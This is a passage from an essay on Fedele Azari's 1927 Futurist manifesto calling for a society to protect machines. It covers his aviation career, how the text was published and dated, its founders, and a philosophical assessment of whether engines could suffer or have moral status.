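# Fedele Azari's Futurist manifesto for a society to protect machines

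## Who was Fedele Azari, and when did the manifesto appear?

"Per una società di protezione delle macchine" ("For a Society for the Protection of Machines") is a short manifesto that the Italian pilot and artist Fedele Azari published in 1927. Azari argued that machines were beginning to live and feel, and he proposed a society to protect them from ill-treatment, modelled on animal protection societies. He belonged to Futurism, an Italian art movement whose members had been praising machines for eighteen years. The manifesto seems less odd alongside other Futurist writing and Azari's own work, much of which he did in aeroplanes, but a reader who doesn't know that context could easily take it for a one-off joke.

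### The machine in Futurism before 1927

The poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded Futurism in February 1909 with a manifesto that praised speed, danger and war and attacked the cult of the past. In its most famous line, which Azari quotes at the start of his own manifesto, he called a racing car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, the ancient Greek statue of a winged goddess in the Louvre. The line was a provocation in the Italy of 1909, because most of the country had no great enthusiasm for technology and Marinetti wanted to change that. Bortulucce (2010), whose article *O Manifesto Futurista "Por uma Sociedade de Proteção das Máquinas"* includes a full Portuguese translation of Azari's text, points out that industry had reached the north almost all at once while the south stayed agrarian, and that 38 per cent of Italians were still illiterate in 1911.

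In his 1920 manifesto "Beyond Communism", Marinetti also gave machines a social purpose. He imagined a "proletariat of geniuses" who would work with industrial machinery, earn the highest wages for the least manual labour, and have their minds free for thought and art. Azari repeated this promise in 1927.

After the First World War the movement entered the phase that historians call second Futurism. Its artists wanted to go beyond pictures of cars and trains and make works that shared the forms and rhythms of machines, which they called "mechanical art". Enrico Prampolini and Ivo Pannaggi were among those who signed the manifesto of that name, which Mancebo Roca (2023), in *El libro-máquina atornillado*, dates to 1922 and Bortulucce to 1923. Some of the writing became religious in tone. In *L'idolo meccanico* ("The Mechanical Idol"), a text of the 1920s, Fillìa, Curtoni and Caligaris discussed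 a new aesthetic of the machine "adored and considered as a symbol", and compared it with the art that earlier peoples had made from their beliefs and customs.

Not all Futurists shared this enthusiasm for machines. In 1923 Ruggero Vasari wrote a play, "The Anguish of the Machines", about a distant planet where a machine-brain rules over people and machines. He later said that he exalted the machine but was also horrified by it, because he thought mechanisation destroys the spirit. Marinetti praised the play anyway. The Fascist government, in power from 1922, preferred rural values. According to the historian Giovanni Lista, whom Bortulucce quotes, Fascists fought hard against the machine aesthetic because it reflected the life of the urban working class. When Azari wrote that we should love machines, he was repeating a belief that many Futurists held but the government did not favour.

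### A pilot among the painters

Azari was born in 1895 and came from Pallanza, on Lake Maggiore. He earned his pilot's licence at the military airfield of Busto Arsizio, north-west of Milan, and served in the war as a squadron lieutenant and reconnaissance photographer, flying a Farman over the Trentino. He joined the Futurists in 1916 through the painter Umberto Boccioni. Two years later, back at Busto Arsizio, he made "expressive flights", in which the aircraft's movements were meant to convey the pilot's states of mind. *Gli "aeropittori", artisti della Provincia con le ali* (Cebrelli, 2023) records these as the first such flights.

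These flights led to his first manifesto, "Il teatro aereo futurista" ("Futurist Aerial Theatre"), in 1919. Azari proposed a theatre with aeroplanes for performers and the sky for a stage. 50skyshades' *Early Aviation in Italy, as Seen Through the Enraptured Lens* reprints an English version, in which he writes that flight is "analogous to dance, but is infinitely superior" because of its grandiose background, its dynamism and the variety of movement it allows. He dropped copies on Milan from the air while the Futurists were holding their national exhibition there. In this theatre the aeroplane replaces the dancer but does not need to feel anything, since the moods on show are the pilot's. The 1927 text goes a good deal further on the question of machine feeling.

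In 1921 Azari and Mario Gastaldi founded the Società Italiana di Aviazione Civile, which Bortulucce describes as the first Italian company with permission to carry civilian passengers for tourism. The company also flew for advertisers, photographers and film-makers. In the manifesto, Azari offers his experience as an aviator and motorist as evidence about how engines behave.

In 1922 Azari met the painter and designer Fortunato Depero in Turin, where Depero was preparing an exhibition. To advertise it, the two went up in a plane with another aviator and dropped five thousand leaflets. Azari then commissioned a portrait of himself from Depero. The following year he opened a gallery in Via Sant'Orsola in Milan and began dealing in Futurist pictures, hoping to sell them abroad. Marinetti made him the movement's first national secretary in 1924. The First Futurist Congress was held that year,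 in Milan on 23 November according to Tonini's *Storia documentaria del Futurismo in Italia 8*. In 1925 Azari helped set up the Italian room at the decorative arts exhibition in Paris.

Azari took up painting late, with Depero as his teacher. His "Prospettive di volo" ("Perspectives of Flight"), shown at the Venice Biennale in 1926, depicts a city at night, distorted by the speed of the aircraft. Art historians often treat it as the first example of aeropainting, a style based on the view from a cockpit, which many Futurists practised in the 1930s. Mancebo Roca observes that light and the geometry of buildings have replaced nature in the picture. The manifesto ends by describing future cities that look much the same, with no trees or animals.

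In 1927 Azari expanded the gallery into the Dinamo-Azari ("Dinamo" was his nickname as an artist). By his own description it was an art workshop, a publishing house, a picture exhibition and a "factory and warehouse of original modernity", and it also bought and sold ideas. The year exhausted him, and at the end of it he withdrew from regular work, but he published a dictionary of aviation terms with Marinetti in 1929. He died in 1930.

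### The dates

The manifesto's publication history is fairly clear, and the best guide to it is Tonini's *Storia documentaria del Futurismo in Italia 9*, a 2024 bookseller's catalogue that describes Futurist printed matter piece by piece. The manifesto came out in the literary weekly *La Fiera Letteraria* on 24 April 1927. The Taveggia press in Milan, which printed most of the Futurists' books, then issued it as a leaflet. The leaflet is undated, but Tonini places it in August or September of the same year. An advertisement in its margin supports this dating, since the book it advertises appeared in August.

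Another of Azari's manifestos, "Vita simultanea futurista" ("Futurist Simultaneous Life"), was published the same way a few weeks later. It appeared in *La Fiera Letteraria* on 19 June, then as a leaflet of the same size from the same press. In it he complained about the hours people waste on sleep, washing and travel, and demanded that students be free to shave during lessons. This gives some idea of his tone that year, when he may have meant some proposals as actual plans and others not.

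Tonini arranges manifestos by date of publication rather than drafting where he can, so Azari may have written the text some time before it was published. But one phrase points to a late date. Azari refers to what Futurism has achieved in "less than twenty years", which is a more natural description of eighteen years than of fifteen.

Tonini names no printing of the manifesto before April 1927, though some accounts date it to 1924. Azari did publish a different manifesto in 1924, "La flora futurista ed equivalenti plastici di odori artificiali", on Futurist flora and artificial scents, to coincide with the Milan congress. Perhaps later writers confused the two, but no source confirms this.

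The society's founding date is less clear. Bortulucce writes that Azari founded it with Marinetti in 1925, but she cites no document for this, and her own translation of the manifesto is hard to reconcile with that date. Near the end, Azari proposes creating a society and describes the functions it could have. He would hardly have proposed a society he had founded two years earlier, unless he wrote the text before 1925 or the founding was only an understanding between him and Marinetti.

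The leaflet is much firmer evidence, because it gives the society a seat, a president and a list of founders. Azari may have collected the names between April and the late summer of 1927. A sheet of Marinetti's official notepaper from those months has a new text on the back about the movement's ideology, which alludes to both of Azari's 1927 manifestos. Earlier versions of the notepaper, from about 1924 to 1926, lack that text. Tonini dates the new notepaper by the manifestos, so it cannot be used to date them or to prove that nobody had heard of machine protection before 1927. On balance, the evidence for 1927 is stronger than the evidence for 1925, for both the society and the text, but the earlier date remains possible.

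### The leaflet, the bolted book and the founders

The leaflet is a single sheet, 29 by 23 centimetres, printed on both sides. In the front margin, Azari advertised a book that his own firm was then publishing, "Depero futurista", which was made in the form of a machine.

"Depero futurista" is a large horizontal album of 234 pages in which Depero advertised fourteen years of his own work. Two aluminium bolts hold it together, and the owner can undo them to remove or add pages. A publicity sheet described the volume as bolted like an engine, dangerous because it could serve as a projectile, and unclassifiable because it would not fit on a shelf with other books. The binding was Azari's contribution. Mancebo Roca, who worked from some thirty letters between the two men, reports that Azari set out his ideas for it in February 1927, two months before the manifesto appeared. He first considered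 wooden nuts but settled on aluminium because of cost. A Milan company supplied the metal parts at cost in return for an advertisement in the book. Azari also approved of leaving out page numbers, which suited a volume that its owner could take apart.

A small shop in Rovereto, Depero's home town, printed the book on a rather crude press from 1909. The shop usually printed death notices and wedding invitations. Azari would have preferred to leave its name out, since he wanted an international publication and had put New York, Paris and Berlin on the title page next to Milan. He also fought with Depero over the cover, telling him in July that he and his firm needed the publicity more because they were unknown and Depero was already famous. The two men announced a thousand copies but made fewer because they lacked money. By 1930 Depero was calling the book a disastrous piece of business, although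 designers such as Kurt Schwitters and Jan Tschichold admired it. It is now among the best-known books of the European avant-garde.

Mancebo Roca connects the bolts with the manifesto, which seems fair. Azari was designing a book that its owner would have to maintain, and in the same months he was asking drivers to look after their engines. The advertisement is also a reason for some caution about the society, because it shows that the sheet also publicized Azari's firm when he badly wanted attention. It does not show that he was insincere, since the Futurists advertised even their most earnest convictions.

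On the back of the leaflet, Azari listed Marinetti as the society's president and named its twelve founders: Azari, Balla, Casavola, Catrizzi, Depero, Dottori, Escodamè, Gerbino, Pannaggi, Prampolini, Russolo and Spano.

Several of these were among the most prominent artists in the movement. Giacomo Balla had been one of its first painters, and in 1915 he and Depero had signed the "Futurist Reconstruction of the Universe", a plan to carry Futurist art into every part of daily life. Luigi Russolo, another painter of the first generation, had written "The Art of Noises" in 1913 and then given up painting for some years to make music out of noise. Prampolini had opened a season of Futurist pantomime in Paris in May 1927. He and Pannaggi had both helped to launch mechanical art, and their involvement links the society directly to it. Gerardo Dottori, also a painter, had decorated the waiting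 room of the seaplane station at Ostia the year before.

The rest were closer to Azari's circle in Milan. Franco Casavola was a composer and Giovanni Gerbino a poet. Both had contributed to the first issue of *L'Antenna*, a Milan magazine, in March 1926, and Catrizzi and Spano had contributed poems. The same issue carried Azari's manifesto on flora, so five of the twelve founders, and the president, had already appeared together in its four pages a year earlier. Fillìa, who had signed "The Mechanical Idol", is not on the list. All twelve were artists, composers or writers, and only Azari had made a career around engines.

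## What does the manifesto say, and what would the society do?

In the first half of the manifesto, Azari praises machines for their beauty and usefulness, as almost any Futurist of the 1920s could have done. Most of its distinctive ideas are in the second half, where he draws on his knowledge of engines to argue that machines are alive to some small degree and that people torment them.

### Beauty and labour

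Azari begins by writing that the Futurists have always treated the machine as the highest aesthetic value, and he credits much of their worldwide influence to this. He says they saw in the machine, which others saw only as a useful invention, a new kind of beauty that would in time make the whole planet geometric, mechanical, artificial and automatic.

Azari writes that machines have already shortened distances and raised the standard of living, and he expects them to end manual labour and poverty, and therefore class struggle. They will make and serve food, demolish and rebuild houses, carry goods and people, and manufacture every object that people need or merely want. This multitude of "silent beings" will work under the command of a privileged few. Their reward will be driving the machines in shifts of a few hours a day, which Azari considers a pleasant pastime.

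The arrangement is odd because the only work left is itself a privilege, an idea that perhaps came naturally to a man who flew for a living and loved it. But Azari doesn't explain who picks the few who do this work, who owns the machines, or how everybody else gets a share of what the machines produce. Without an answer to the last question, plentiful goods would not end poverty. Bortulucce connects the Futurists' hopes for mechanised labour with Paul Lafargue, a French socialist who thought that machines would free everyone for leisure and the arts. Azari makes the same promise but leaves out Lafargue's political argument that this freedom is a right all people have.

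### An improved human being

Azari calls the machine the daughter of our brain, meaning that an inventor considers all the movements that could do a job and keeps the most precise and effective one. A mechanical planer, for example, cuts in a straight line where a knife in the hand would waver. Inventors have done the same with animal movement, replacing legs with the wheel, fins with the ship's propeller and beating wings with the glide of an aeroplane. In his view the machine makes up for the unruliness, weakness and inconstancy of animals, and he adds in brackets that people are animals too.

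Azari then equates the machine with man perfected and multiplied. He says that an adding machine never gets a sum wrong, that cars and aeroplanes do not tire, and that good dynamos run for years with hardly any maintenance. His best example is the automatic telephone, which connects callers without an operator and so allows twenty different conversations in a quarter of an hour. He thinks this matters more in practice than the invention of the telephone itself, and his only reason is that it removed the human operator.

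Bortulucce finds a kind of humanism in the manifesto. On her reading, humanity keeps its place at the centre of the universe by allying itself with machines, and people who preserve machines preserve themselves. Azari's forecast about labour fits this reading well enough, since the machines work and people benefit, but what he says about the telephone fits poorly because he treats the operator as a fault in the system. His praise of machines as tireless and constant also fits awkwardly with his later appeal to readers to pity exhausted engines and believe that engines have moods.

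### The embryo of instinct

Azari makes his central claim under a heading in which he calls the machine a living being. He writes that Futurists can already sense in machines "an embryo of life-instinct and of mechanical intelligence". In his account, the inventor puts it into the machine while making it, presumably through the choice of movements that Azari has just described. He says this instinct and intelligence become almost autonomous once the machine starts to move and work by itself, even though a person still steers and brakes.

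Azari hedges this claim twice, with "embryo" and "almost". He calls existing machines the first beings of a future generation, so he believes that something has begun in them that will grow, not that a car of 1927 already thinks. A few weeks later, he used the same image for people in "Vita simultanea futurista". In the extracts that Tonini prints, he calls simultaneity, the ability to do several things at once, a marvellous faculty that is still embryonic and that Futurists want to train. So when Azari calls something embryonic, he is describing what he expects it to become more than what it can do now.

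On this account, a machine's life also depends on its running. Azari doesn't say whether a parked car has any life, but all the wrongs he goes on to describe are done to a running engine.

As evidence of machine intelligence, Azari lists machines that talk, calculators (popularly called "steel brains"), which he says reason, and telemechanics, or remote control, which already lets people drive a car or fly an aeroplane with nobody in it. Each device can do one thing, but he expects engineers to combine them into machines that take spoken instructions and carry out the job with complete precision. This forecast has aged better than his others, but it concerns only what machines will be able to do, so he needs separate evidence that they feel anything.

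### Two observations about engines

He first appeals to common experience as evidence for this. Many people who run machines, he says, know that the machines are affected by the weather, the time of day, a move to new surroundings or a change of operator. He has no doubt that machines are sensitive and touchy, and he even credits them with solidarity. He gives two cases he noticed himself as a pilot and motorist.

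The first comes from airfields. Azari says that sometimes all or nearly all the engines on a field are hard to start or run badly at the same time, regardless of maintenance, temperature or atmosphere.

His second case is the electric starter, a small motor that turns a car's engine over so the driver doesn't have to crank it by hand. Starters had been working better for some time, and Azari says that this was true of the old ones as well as the latest, better-made models. At first, he says, they were "few, timid and hesitant" and refused to work, and motorists often had to get out and use the crank. He offers the improvement as another example of solidarity, so he seems to think that the old starters gained confidence as more starters came onto the roads.

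In both cases Azari dismisses the ordinary explanation in half a sentence. He names no airfield and gives no dates or numbers, so nobody could have checked either story. He also treats the weather inconsistently. When he lists the things that affect machines, he takes the weather's effect as a sign of their sensitivity, but in the airfield story he has to rule the weather out as a rival explanation.

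### The offences

From here on Azari compares machines with animals rather than with people. Traversi (2025) recounts in *Gli animali nel mito, nella storia e nel codice penale* that the philosopher René Descartes had already described animals as machines that act on automatic impulses, and had compared their skills with those of a clock, which keeps time better than we do. This view gave people a reason to worry less about animals, but Azari uses a similar comparison to argue that we should worry more about machines.

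Azari claims that everyone who works with machines recognises the first signs of life in them, but that countless "brutes" have no respect for the rhythm of an engine. In his view, they put machines through needless treatment that amounts to torture, although these beings deserve our gratitude. He then describes the most common offences and compares each to a way of mistreating animals.

The first is to race an engine repeatedly for no reason, for example while the car is out of gear. With no load, the engine speeds up without moving the car. Azari compares this to whipping a horse while holding it back with the reins.

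The second is to climb a hill in too high a gear. A driver should change down so that the engine can turn faster and pull harder. To Azari, a driver who doesn't is as guilty as someone who rushes overloaded pack animals up the same slope.

The third is to run a machine without enough oil or cooling water, which Azari considers worse than keeping an animal without food. He adds in parentheses that a machine that lacks only fuel will stop "without damage and without suffering".

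This remark reveals more about his idea of harm than anything else in the list. A hungry animal suffers because it goes on living without what it needs, but an engine without fuel isn't running, so on Azari's view it doesn't suffer. For him, harming a machine means making it work in a way that destroys it. By the same reasoning, switching a machine off wouldn't harm it, though Azari doesn't discuss this or the scrapping of old machines.

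Azari also tells a story from the war, when the army was turning all sorts of men into drivers at short notice. One of them drove a heavy military lorry from Turin to Brescia, more than 200 kilometres, entirely in first gear. He stopped only now and then to put water in the radiator, and could not understand why it was so hot. The journey ruined the "heroic" engine, which Azari says nobody avenged. He calls the driver a torturer of machines but allows that he was perhaps more unfortunate than guilty.

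It is hard not to suspect a joke here, and Azari must have known that this was funny, but the mechanical advice is sound. Every one of these habits wears out or wrecks an engine, and a driving instructor of the time could have given the same list without mentioning suffering.

Azari adds that any pilot or driver worthy of the name can understand the distress of an engine that seizes up for lack of oil, and that the more sensitive ones already step in when they see an engine mistreated. Drivers often shout at a colleague who mistreats an engine, he says, especially one who races it, because everyone can hear the noise.

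### The proposal

Azari wants to turn this shouting into an organised society with one purpose, to protect "the life and rhythm of machines" and make people respect them. It would look after engines in particular, because he considers them the most sociable machines. Besides the sufferings he has described, he mentions economic, social and aesthetic reasons for founding it, but doesn't explain them at this point.

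Azari says very little about how the society would work. It could have "functions and means" like those of the existing animal-protection society, which it would gradually replace. He named a president and founders in the leaflet, but the text has no rules for members, no inspectors and no penalties. Although he calls the drivers' habits offences, he asks for no machine rights and drafts no law, at least in Bortulucce's translation. He wants a body that will press people to behave better.

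Azari justifies the replacement by predicting that animals will vanish from the earth, leaving a society for their protection with nothing to protect. He observes that horses, dogs and wild animals are slowly but steadily becoming fewer. He also expects artificial food to replace meat and vegetables before long, after which nobody will need to keep livestock or grow crops.

Near the end of the manifesto, Azari describes the cities of the future, built in reinforced concrete, steel and crystal, and brilliantly lit, fast and silent. They will be free of old stone and stucco, of animals, and of trees and gardens, which he calls vegetable mould. He then writes the word "machines" five times in a row and ends by calling on his readers to love and protect them.

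In his 1924 manifesto on flora, which the art-history archive Memofonte reproduces, Azari had already proposed replacing plants with wholly invented flowers in violent colours and intense scents. He pointed to Depero, who was painting and building flowers that do not exist in nature. But by 1927 he was content to lose animals without making artificial ones, unless the machines were meant to replace them.

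Azari is an odd successor to the animal-protection movement. His comparisons persuade only readers who already dislike seeing a horse whipped, yet he asks those readers to look forward to a world without horses.

### Animal protection in Italy at the time

Azari refers to the existing animal-protection society without saying which one he means. According to Gulino, who has written on the history of Italian rules for animal experiments, arguments for protecting animals had by then grown into political movements, or at least associations. Florence had a society by 1873. Traversi dates the national body, the Ente Nazionale per la Protezione degli Animali, to 1938, eleven years after the manifesto.

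A case from Austrian-ruled Trieste gives some idea of the "functions and means" Azari could have had in mind. A guard caught a coachman whose donkey could barely pull its overloaded cart of planks. Bystanders complained about the cruelty, and the authorities issued a penal order against the coachman. The Vienna animal-protection society also intervened on behalf of working animals in Trieste. Azari's drivers who shout at each other about racing engines act much like those bystanders, but they had no authority to complain to.

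The law also protected animals. Article 491 of the 1889 penal code dealt with their ill-treatment, and on 12 June 1913 Parliament passed the first major Italian statute on animal protection, which referred to that article. The references to the 1889 code remained long after it was no longer in force, until *Legge 189 2004* (2004) replaced them with references to the present code, chiefly to its article 727.

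Article 727 belongs to the penal code of 1930, too late for Azari to have borrowed from it but close enough in date to compare. Before 1993, it covered anyone who was cruel to animals or needlessly subjected them to excessive labour or torture (reprinted in Comune di Massa, 2023). Azari's complaint is very similar, since he too objects to needless mistreatment and calls it torture. "Excessive labour" also fairly describes the climb in too high a gear and the drive to Brescia. Running an engine without oil is closer to neglect, which that part of the article did not mention. Courts have since dealt with neglect under newer provisions, and Traversi cites convictions of people who left dogs or cats shut up without food or water.

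The word "needlessly" allows exceptions in both texts. A carter may work a horse hard when there is a good reason, and a pilot could open the throttle fully to clear a line of trees. Azari does not mention motor races or factory tests, in which people push engines to breaking point on purpose. The nearest equivalent for animals is the laboratory experiment, where, as Gulino describes, the concern was to limit the suffering as far as possible.

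Azari and the lawmakers differed more over who the victim was. Parliament created a new group of offences in 2004 and placed them under the title of crimes against "the feeling for animals". Traversi explains that the law therefore protected people's feeling about animals, and began to protect the animals themselves only with the 2025 reform. Azari also had human interests in mind, but the victim in his list of offences is always the engine.

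## Do Azari's reasons show that machines deserve protection?

Azari's accusation that drivers torture their engines makes sense only if an engine can be tortured. He gives reasons for thinking it can, but a reader may fairly wonder whether he believed them.

### Joke, advertisement or belief?

The Futurists enjoyed outraging people, and it is often hard to tell what they meant. Romeo (2022), in *Lei, Robot*, writes that Marinetti's pronouncements always raise a suspicion of charlatanry and that many come close to self-parody. In 1910 Marinetti announced that wings lay asleep in human flesh, and added that he said this without a smile. But Romeo also points out that Marinetti glorified war and later fought in one.

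At least one of the society's founders also liked jokes. *Ivo Pannaggi* (2026) describes the "mechanical ballet" that Pannaggi and Vinicio Paladini staged in Rome in 1922. Two motorcycles on a balcony provided the music, and one dancer's costume was so bulky that he could only move like a robot. Other Futurists warned readers when they were exaggerating, but Azari gives no such warning. Fillìa, for example, says in the 1925 text of *L'idolo meccanico* that he is proposing a sacred art of the machine "paradoxically".

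Much of Azari's language was also borrowed from other Futurists. In the story that opens the *Manifesto del futurismo*, Marinetti's car lies in a ditch like a beached shark, everyone thinks it is dead, and he revives it with a caress. In 1912 he called the motor a new instinctive animal. When Azari finds an "embryo of life-instinct" in machines, he may be repeating a figure of speech that his friends had used for years. The movement's notepaper of 1926, which Tonini transcribes, even lists "artificial optimism" among the Futurist virtues.

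Azari could have been sincere about defending engines, although the leaflet's advertisement for the bolted book invites a more cynical reading. Camillini (2020), in *Fortunato Depero and Depero futurista 1913–1927*, calls the book a self-promotional tool. But Azari had published the text months before he printed the leaflet. Bortulucce also quotes Giovanni Lista, who says that Marinetti considered advertising inherent in modern art, and an artist who agreed could see no conflict between selling a book and defending engines on the same sheet.

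The best evidence that Azari was serious is how accurate his complaints are. He knows exactly what bad drivers do, and he points out that an engine without fuel does not suffer. A satirist would have said that it does, because that is funnier, but Azari cared more about getting the mechanics right.

The twelve founders are weaker evidence, since an artist could easily lend his name to a friend's society. Marinetti, the society's president, was himself less reverent about machines in public. On 28 April 1927, four days after the manifesto appeared, he introduced a dancer in one of Pannaggi's mechanical costumes at a Rome theatre. According to a newspaper report that *Ivo Pannaggi* quotes, he told the audience that the Futurist aesthetic was not "the stupid worship of the machine" but an interpretation of what machines teach about order and precision. He was talking about art rather than the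 care of engines, but a person can learn precision from a machine without supposing that it feels anything.

Bortulucce takes Azari more or less at his word. She thinks he is concerned with the machine itself, not only with the machine as a symbol or metaphor, and wants a fellowship between people and mechanical beings. But on her humanist reading, people protect machines to preserve themselves, which is different from protecting machines for their own sake. Only the latter reason requires Azari to show that something can go badly for a machine in a way that counts morally.

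My guess is that Azari was serious about bad driving and only half serious about engines having feelings. Readers can test his argument however serious he was.

### The argument and its evidence

Put plainly, Azari argues like this:

1. Running engines have the beginnings of life and feeling.
2. Careless drivers make engines suffer for no good reason.
3. It is wrong to make any being suffer for no good reason.
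4. So people should organise to protect engines, as they already do to protect animals.

Anyone who supports animal protection accepts that needless suffering is wrong, and would probably accept that a society is a sensible way to prevent it. Azari's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether engines are sentient, that is, whether they have experiences that feel good or bad.

Azari's general evidence, that machines respond to the weather, the hour and a change of operator, is weak. A barometer also responds to the weather, and a machine may run differently under a new driver because two drivers rarely handle a throttle in the same way. His remaining evidence is two observations that he offers as signs of solidarity among machines.

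The airfield story has several ordinary explanations. Engines on one field stand in the same air all night and often run on petrol from the same store. Damp can settle on ignition parts and let current leak. Cold thickens the oil and makes petrol slow to vaporise, and water in one fuel delivery would affect every aircraft that used it. Azari rules out the weather but never mentions fuel. He may also remember selectively, because a pilot remembers the morning when nothing would start and forgets the many mornings when one engine in ten was difficult.

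A ground crew could have largely settled the matter in a season. They would log every start along with the humidity, temperature and batch of petrol, then refill half the aircraft from another store and keep a few in a warm, dry shed. If only the refilled engines started, the petrol was to blame. To support solidarity, the crew would have to find something like a sound engine, with its own fuel and dry shed, that failed whenever its neighbours failed and recovered when moved to another field.

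Even that would not show fellow feeling, because machines can influence one another without caring about one another. In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same support fell into step, and he traced this to tiny movements of the support. Azari would also need to explain how one engine affects the next and why feeling is involved.

The improvement in old electric starters is easier to explain. Drivers had learned how to use them, and garages had learned to look after the batteries and replace worn parts. Owners had also scrapped or removed the worst early starters, so those still in use by 1927 were the good ones. To test these explanations against Azari's, a mechanic could take an early starter that had spent ten years in a cupboard, clean it, connect a fresh battery and hand it to an experienced driver. If it worked well at once,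 the influence of other starters would not be needed to explain its performance. If Azari were right, a well-kept starter on an island with no other cars should remain unreliable for years.

Neither observation, then, gives much reason to believe that engines feel.

### Suffering and damage

Azari's remark about oil and fuel is more useful because it shows how he uses the word "suffering". When an engine runs without oil, metal rubs on metal, the parts heat up and expand, and a piston jams in its cylinder. An engine that runs out of fuel will start again once somebody fills the tank. Azari finds suffering only where there is the kind of damage that running without oil causes. He never mentions an engine that suffers without wear or breaks without suffering.

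In animals, suffering and injury often occur separately. A dog can be terrified without being injured, a vet can cut into an anaesthetised horse without hurting it, and a tumour can grow for months before the animal feels anything. We need two words to describe such cases. One word is enough for Azari's engines, because a mechanic could replace "suffering" with "damage" wherever Azari writes it and predict the same events.

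Azari could rightly reply that animal pain also mostly follows injury, and that a creature whose pain followed injury perfectly would still be in pain. But injury is not the only evidence that animals feel pain. They have nerves that carry the signal, and they guard their wounds and learn to avoid whatever hurt them. A driver could race the engine of a 1927 car every morning for a year, and the car would never learn to resist. Without evidence of that kind, saying that the car suffers adds nothing to what a mechanic already knows about the damage.

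### Is damage enough?

A defender of Azari might drop the claim that machines feel and argue that damage is reason enough to protect them. Oil is good for an engine in the ordinary sense that it helps the engine do what it is for. Philosophers would call this a functional good, and a thing can have one without feeling anything, as a tree does when water is good for it. The question is whether having a functional good gives a thing moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake.

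The philosopher John Basl argues in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) that we should treat current machines as having no mental life, so any interests they have must come from something else, most plausibly their functions. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts, and a piston is for turning a crankshaft because engineers chose it to do that. If the heart's function gives a mindless organism an interest in a working heart, it is hard to see why the piston's function shouldn't give the engine a similar interest. Basl calls these "teleo interests", from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

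So Basl allows that an engine may have interests, but he thinks nobody ever needs to consider them when deciding what to do. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he uses the comparison between machines and organisms to argue against the view that every living thing has moral status. He argues that if function were enough to give a tree moral status, it would also be enough for a car, and it plainly isn't.

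The best reply to Azari is that organisms have a good of their own in a way that machines don't. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that each organism is a centre of life pursuing its own good, while a machine has only the purposes its makers gave it. The origin of a purpose can't be the whole difference, because farmers have bred wheat for human ends for thousands of years and a drought is still bad for the wheat. A better version of the argument is that a tree builds and repairs itself and its parts work to keep it alive, while an engine's parts work to transport people and wear out in the process.

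I think this is a reasonable answer to Basl on behalf of trees, although it leaves open why keeping oneself going should matter morally if nobody is there to mind. It doesn't help Azari, because it defends the moral status of living things by excluding engines. He begins an answer when he says that what the inventor puts into the machine becomes almost independent once the machine is running. But the engines he knew could not find fuel, replace a worn bearing or do anything else to keep themselves in existence.

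A defender could still say that engines count a tiny amount, so that any decent human purpose outweighs them but pointless damage remains wrong. This fits Azari's position, since he only objects to damage "without need". But the same argument would apply to landmines. A landmine is made to explode, and an engineer who disarms one prevents it from doing the only thing it is for. Hardly anyone would say that this wrongs the mine even slightly and that the lives saved make up for it. The natural conclusion is that the mine's function never counted, and that an engine's doesn't either.

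### Does cruelty to engines harm the driver?

One could also defend the manifesto without claiming that engines matter for their own sake. Immanuel Kant believed that people owe duties only to people, but he still condemned cruelty to animals. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that such cruelty dulls our sympathy for suffering and so weakens a feeling that helps us treat other people well. He also included gratitude for the long service of an old horse or dog among these indirect duties, which are duties to treat something well for the sake of people. Azari also thinks we owe machines gratitude, so Kant's argument might seem to support him.

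Kant's explanation doesn't fit the drivers Azari describes well, though. It depends on a person who notices suffering, feels some sympathy and overrides it. The army driver who ruined his lorry on the way to Brescia noticed no suffering. He kept stopping to give the lorry water, so if anything he was trying to look after it. He was ignorant of gearboxes, which doesn't make a person callous.

The argument best fits a driver who already sees engines as Azari does, hears one labouring, feels sorry for it and carries on regardless. That driver may well be practising callousness. But the society would have to teach drivers to pity engines before they could harden themselves by ignoring that pity, so it would be creating part of the problem it wanted to solve.

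Another of Kant's arguments is closer to Azari's. Kant thought it wrong to wantonly destroy beautiful things in nature, even lifeless ones such as crystals, because doing so weakens our ability to love something without wanting to use it. A Futurist who found engines beautiful could object to wrecking one for fun on the same grounds. This is a good argument against vandalism, but most of the people Azari criticizes mistreat machines through clumsiness or haste.

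The stronger human reasons for protecting machines are more ordinary. An engine that seizes in the air can kill everyone on board, and a ruined lorry costs its owner money and strands someone's goods. Azari says he has economic and social reasons for his society, and these would be obvious examples. They also fit Bortulucce's humanist reading. But they only support driving lessons and regular servicing, and don't show that a mistreated engine is itself a victim.

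### Kin, servants and the end of animals

If Azari were right that machines feel, his vision of the future would look much worse. He calls the machine the daughter of our brain, yet he wants a multitude of machines to do all the world's work under the command of a few people. If those machines can suffer, we should ask whether they ought to work at all, but Azari asks only that drivers not work them badly. Animal protection societies took roughly the same approach to carthorses, so his position is consistent with theirs.

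His farewell to the animals is awkward for a similar reason. Azari follows Marinetti, who announced in 1912, in a passage that Romeo quotes, that the mechanical kingdom was beginning after the animal kingdom. A person can oppose whipping horses and also look forward to a world without them, provided that people stop breeding them and nobody hurts the ones that remain. But Azari defends machines partly because they have earned our gratitude, and horses had earned it too by pulling carts for thousands of years. He is ready to lose them as soon as something more useful comes along, so his gratitude would not protect an old engine either once a newer model arrived.

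His promise of liberation also had a critic inside the movement, Ruggero Vasari, whose play "The Anguish of the Machines" opened in Paris on 27 April 1927, three days after the manifesto appeared. In Romeo's account of the play, a machine-brain picks up the will of three despots and turns it into orders. Nearly everyone else is one of the "condemned to the machines", who wear helmets with small antennae and move as though pulled by invisible wires. The men have banished women to a separate continent and want to end human reproduction. Their regime collapses, and Romeo thinks its attempt to get rid of the human element weakens it.

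Azari had praised the automatic telephone for getting rid of the human element too. Both he and Vasari imagined a few people commanding a silent, obedient multitude, but in Vasari's play most of the multitude is human. Vasari, who believed that mechanisation destroys the spirit, asked what happens to people who have to live at the pace of machines. Azari avoids the question by assuming that machines will do all the work and that everyone will share the benefits.

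The society's leading figures do not seem to have shared Vasari's fear. Pannaggi designed costumes for the play, but according to *Ivo Pannaggi* he made the condemned into energetic creatures with names like G/H2 and left out the woman who tries to distract the engineer from his mission. Vasari preferred another designer's stiff, feeble slaves. Marinetti presented Pannaggi's G/H2 costume in Rome on 28 April and did not mention the play in his speech.

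Neither a play nor a manifesto can prove how mechanisation will turn out, but Vasari did notice a kind of harm that Azari's list of offences leaves out. The society's stated purpose would have given its members a reason to object if somebody ran the machine-brain without oil, but no reason to object to what was happening to the people in the helmets.

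## What became of the society and its idea?

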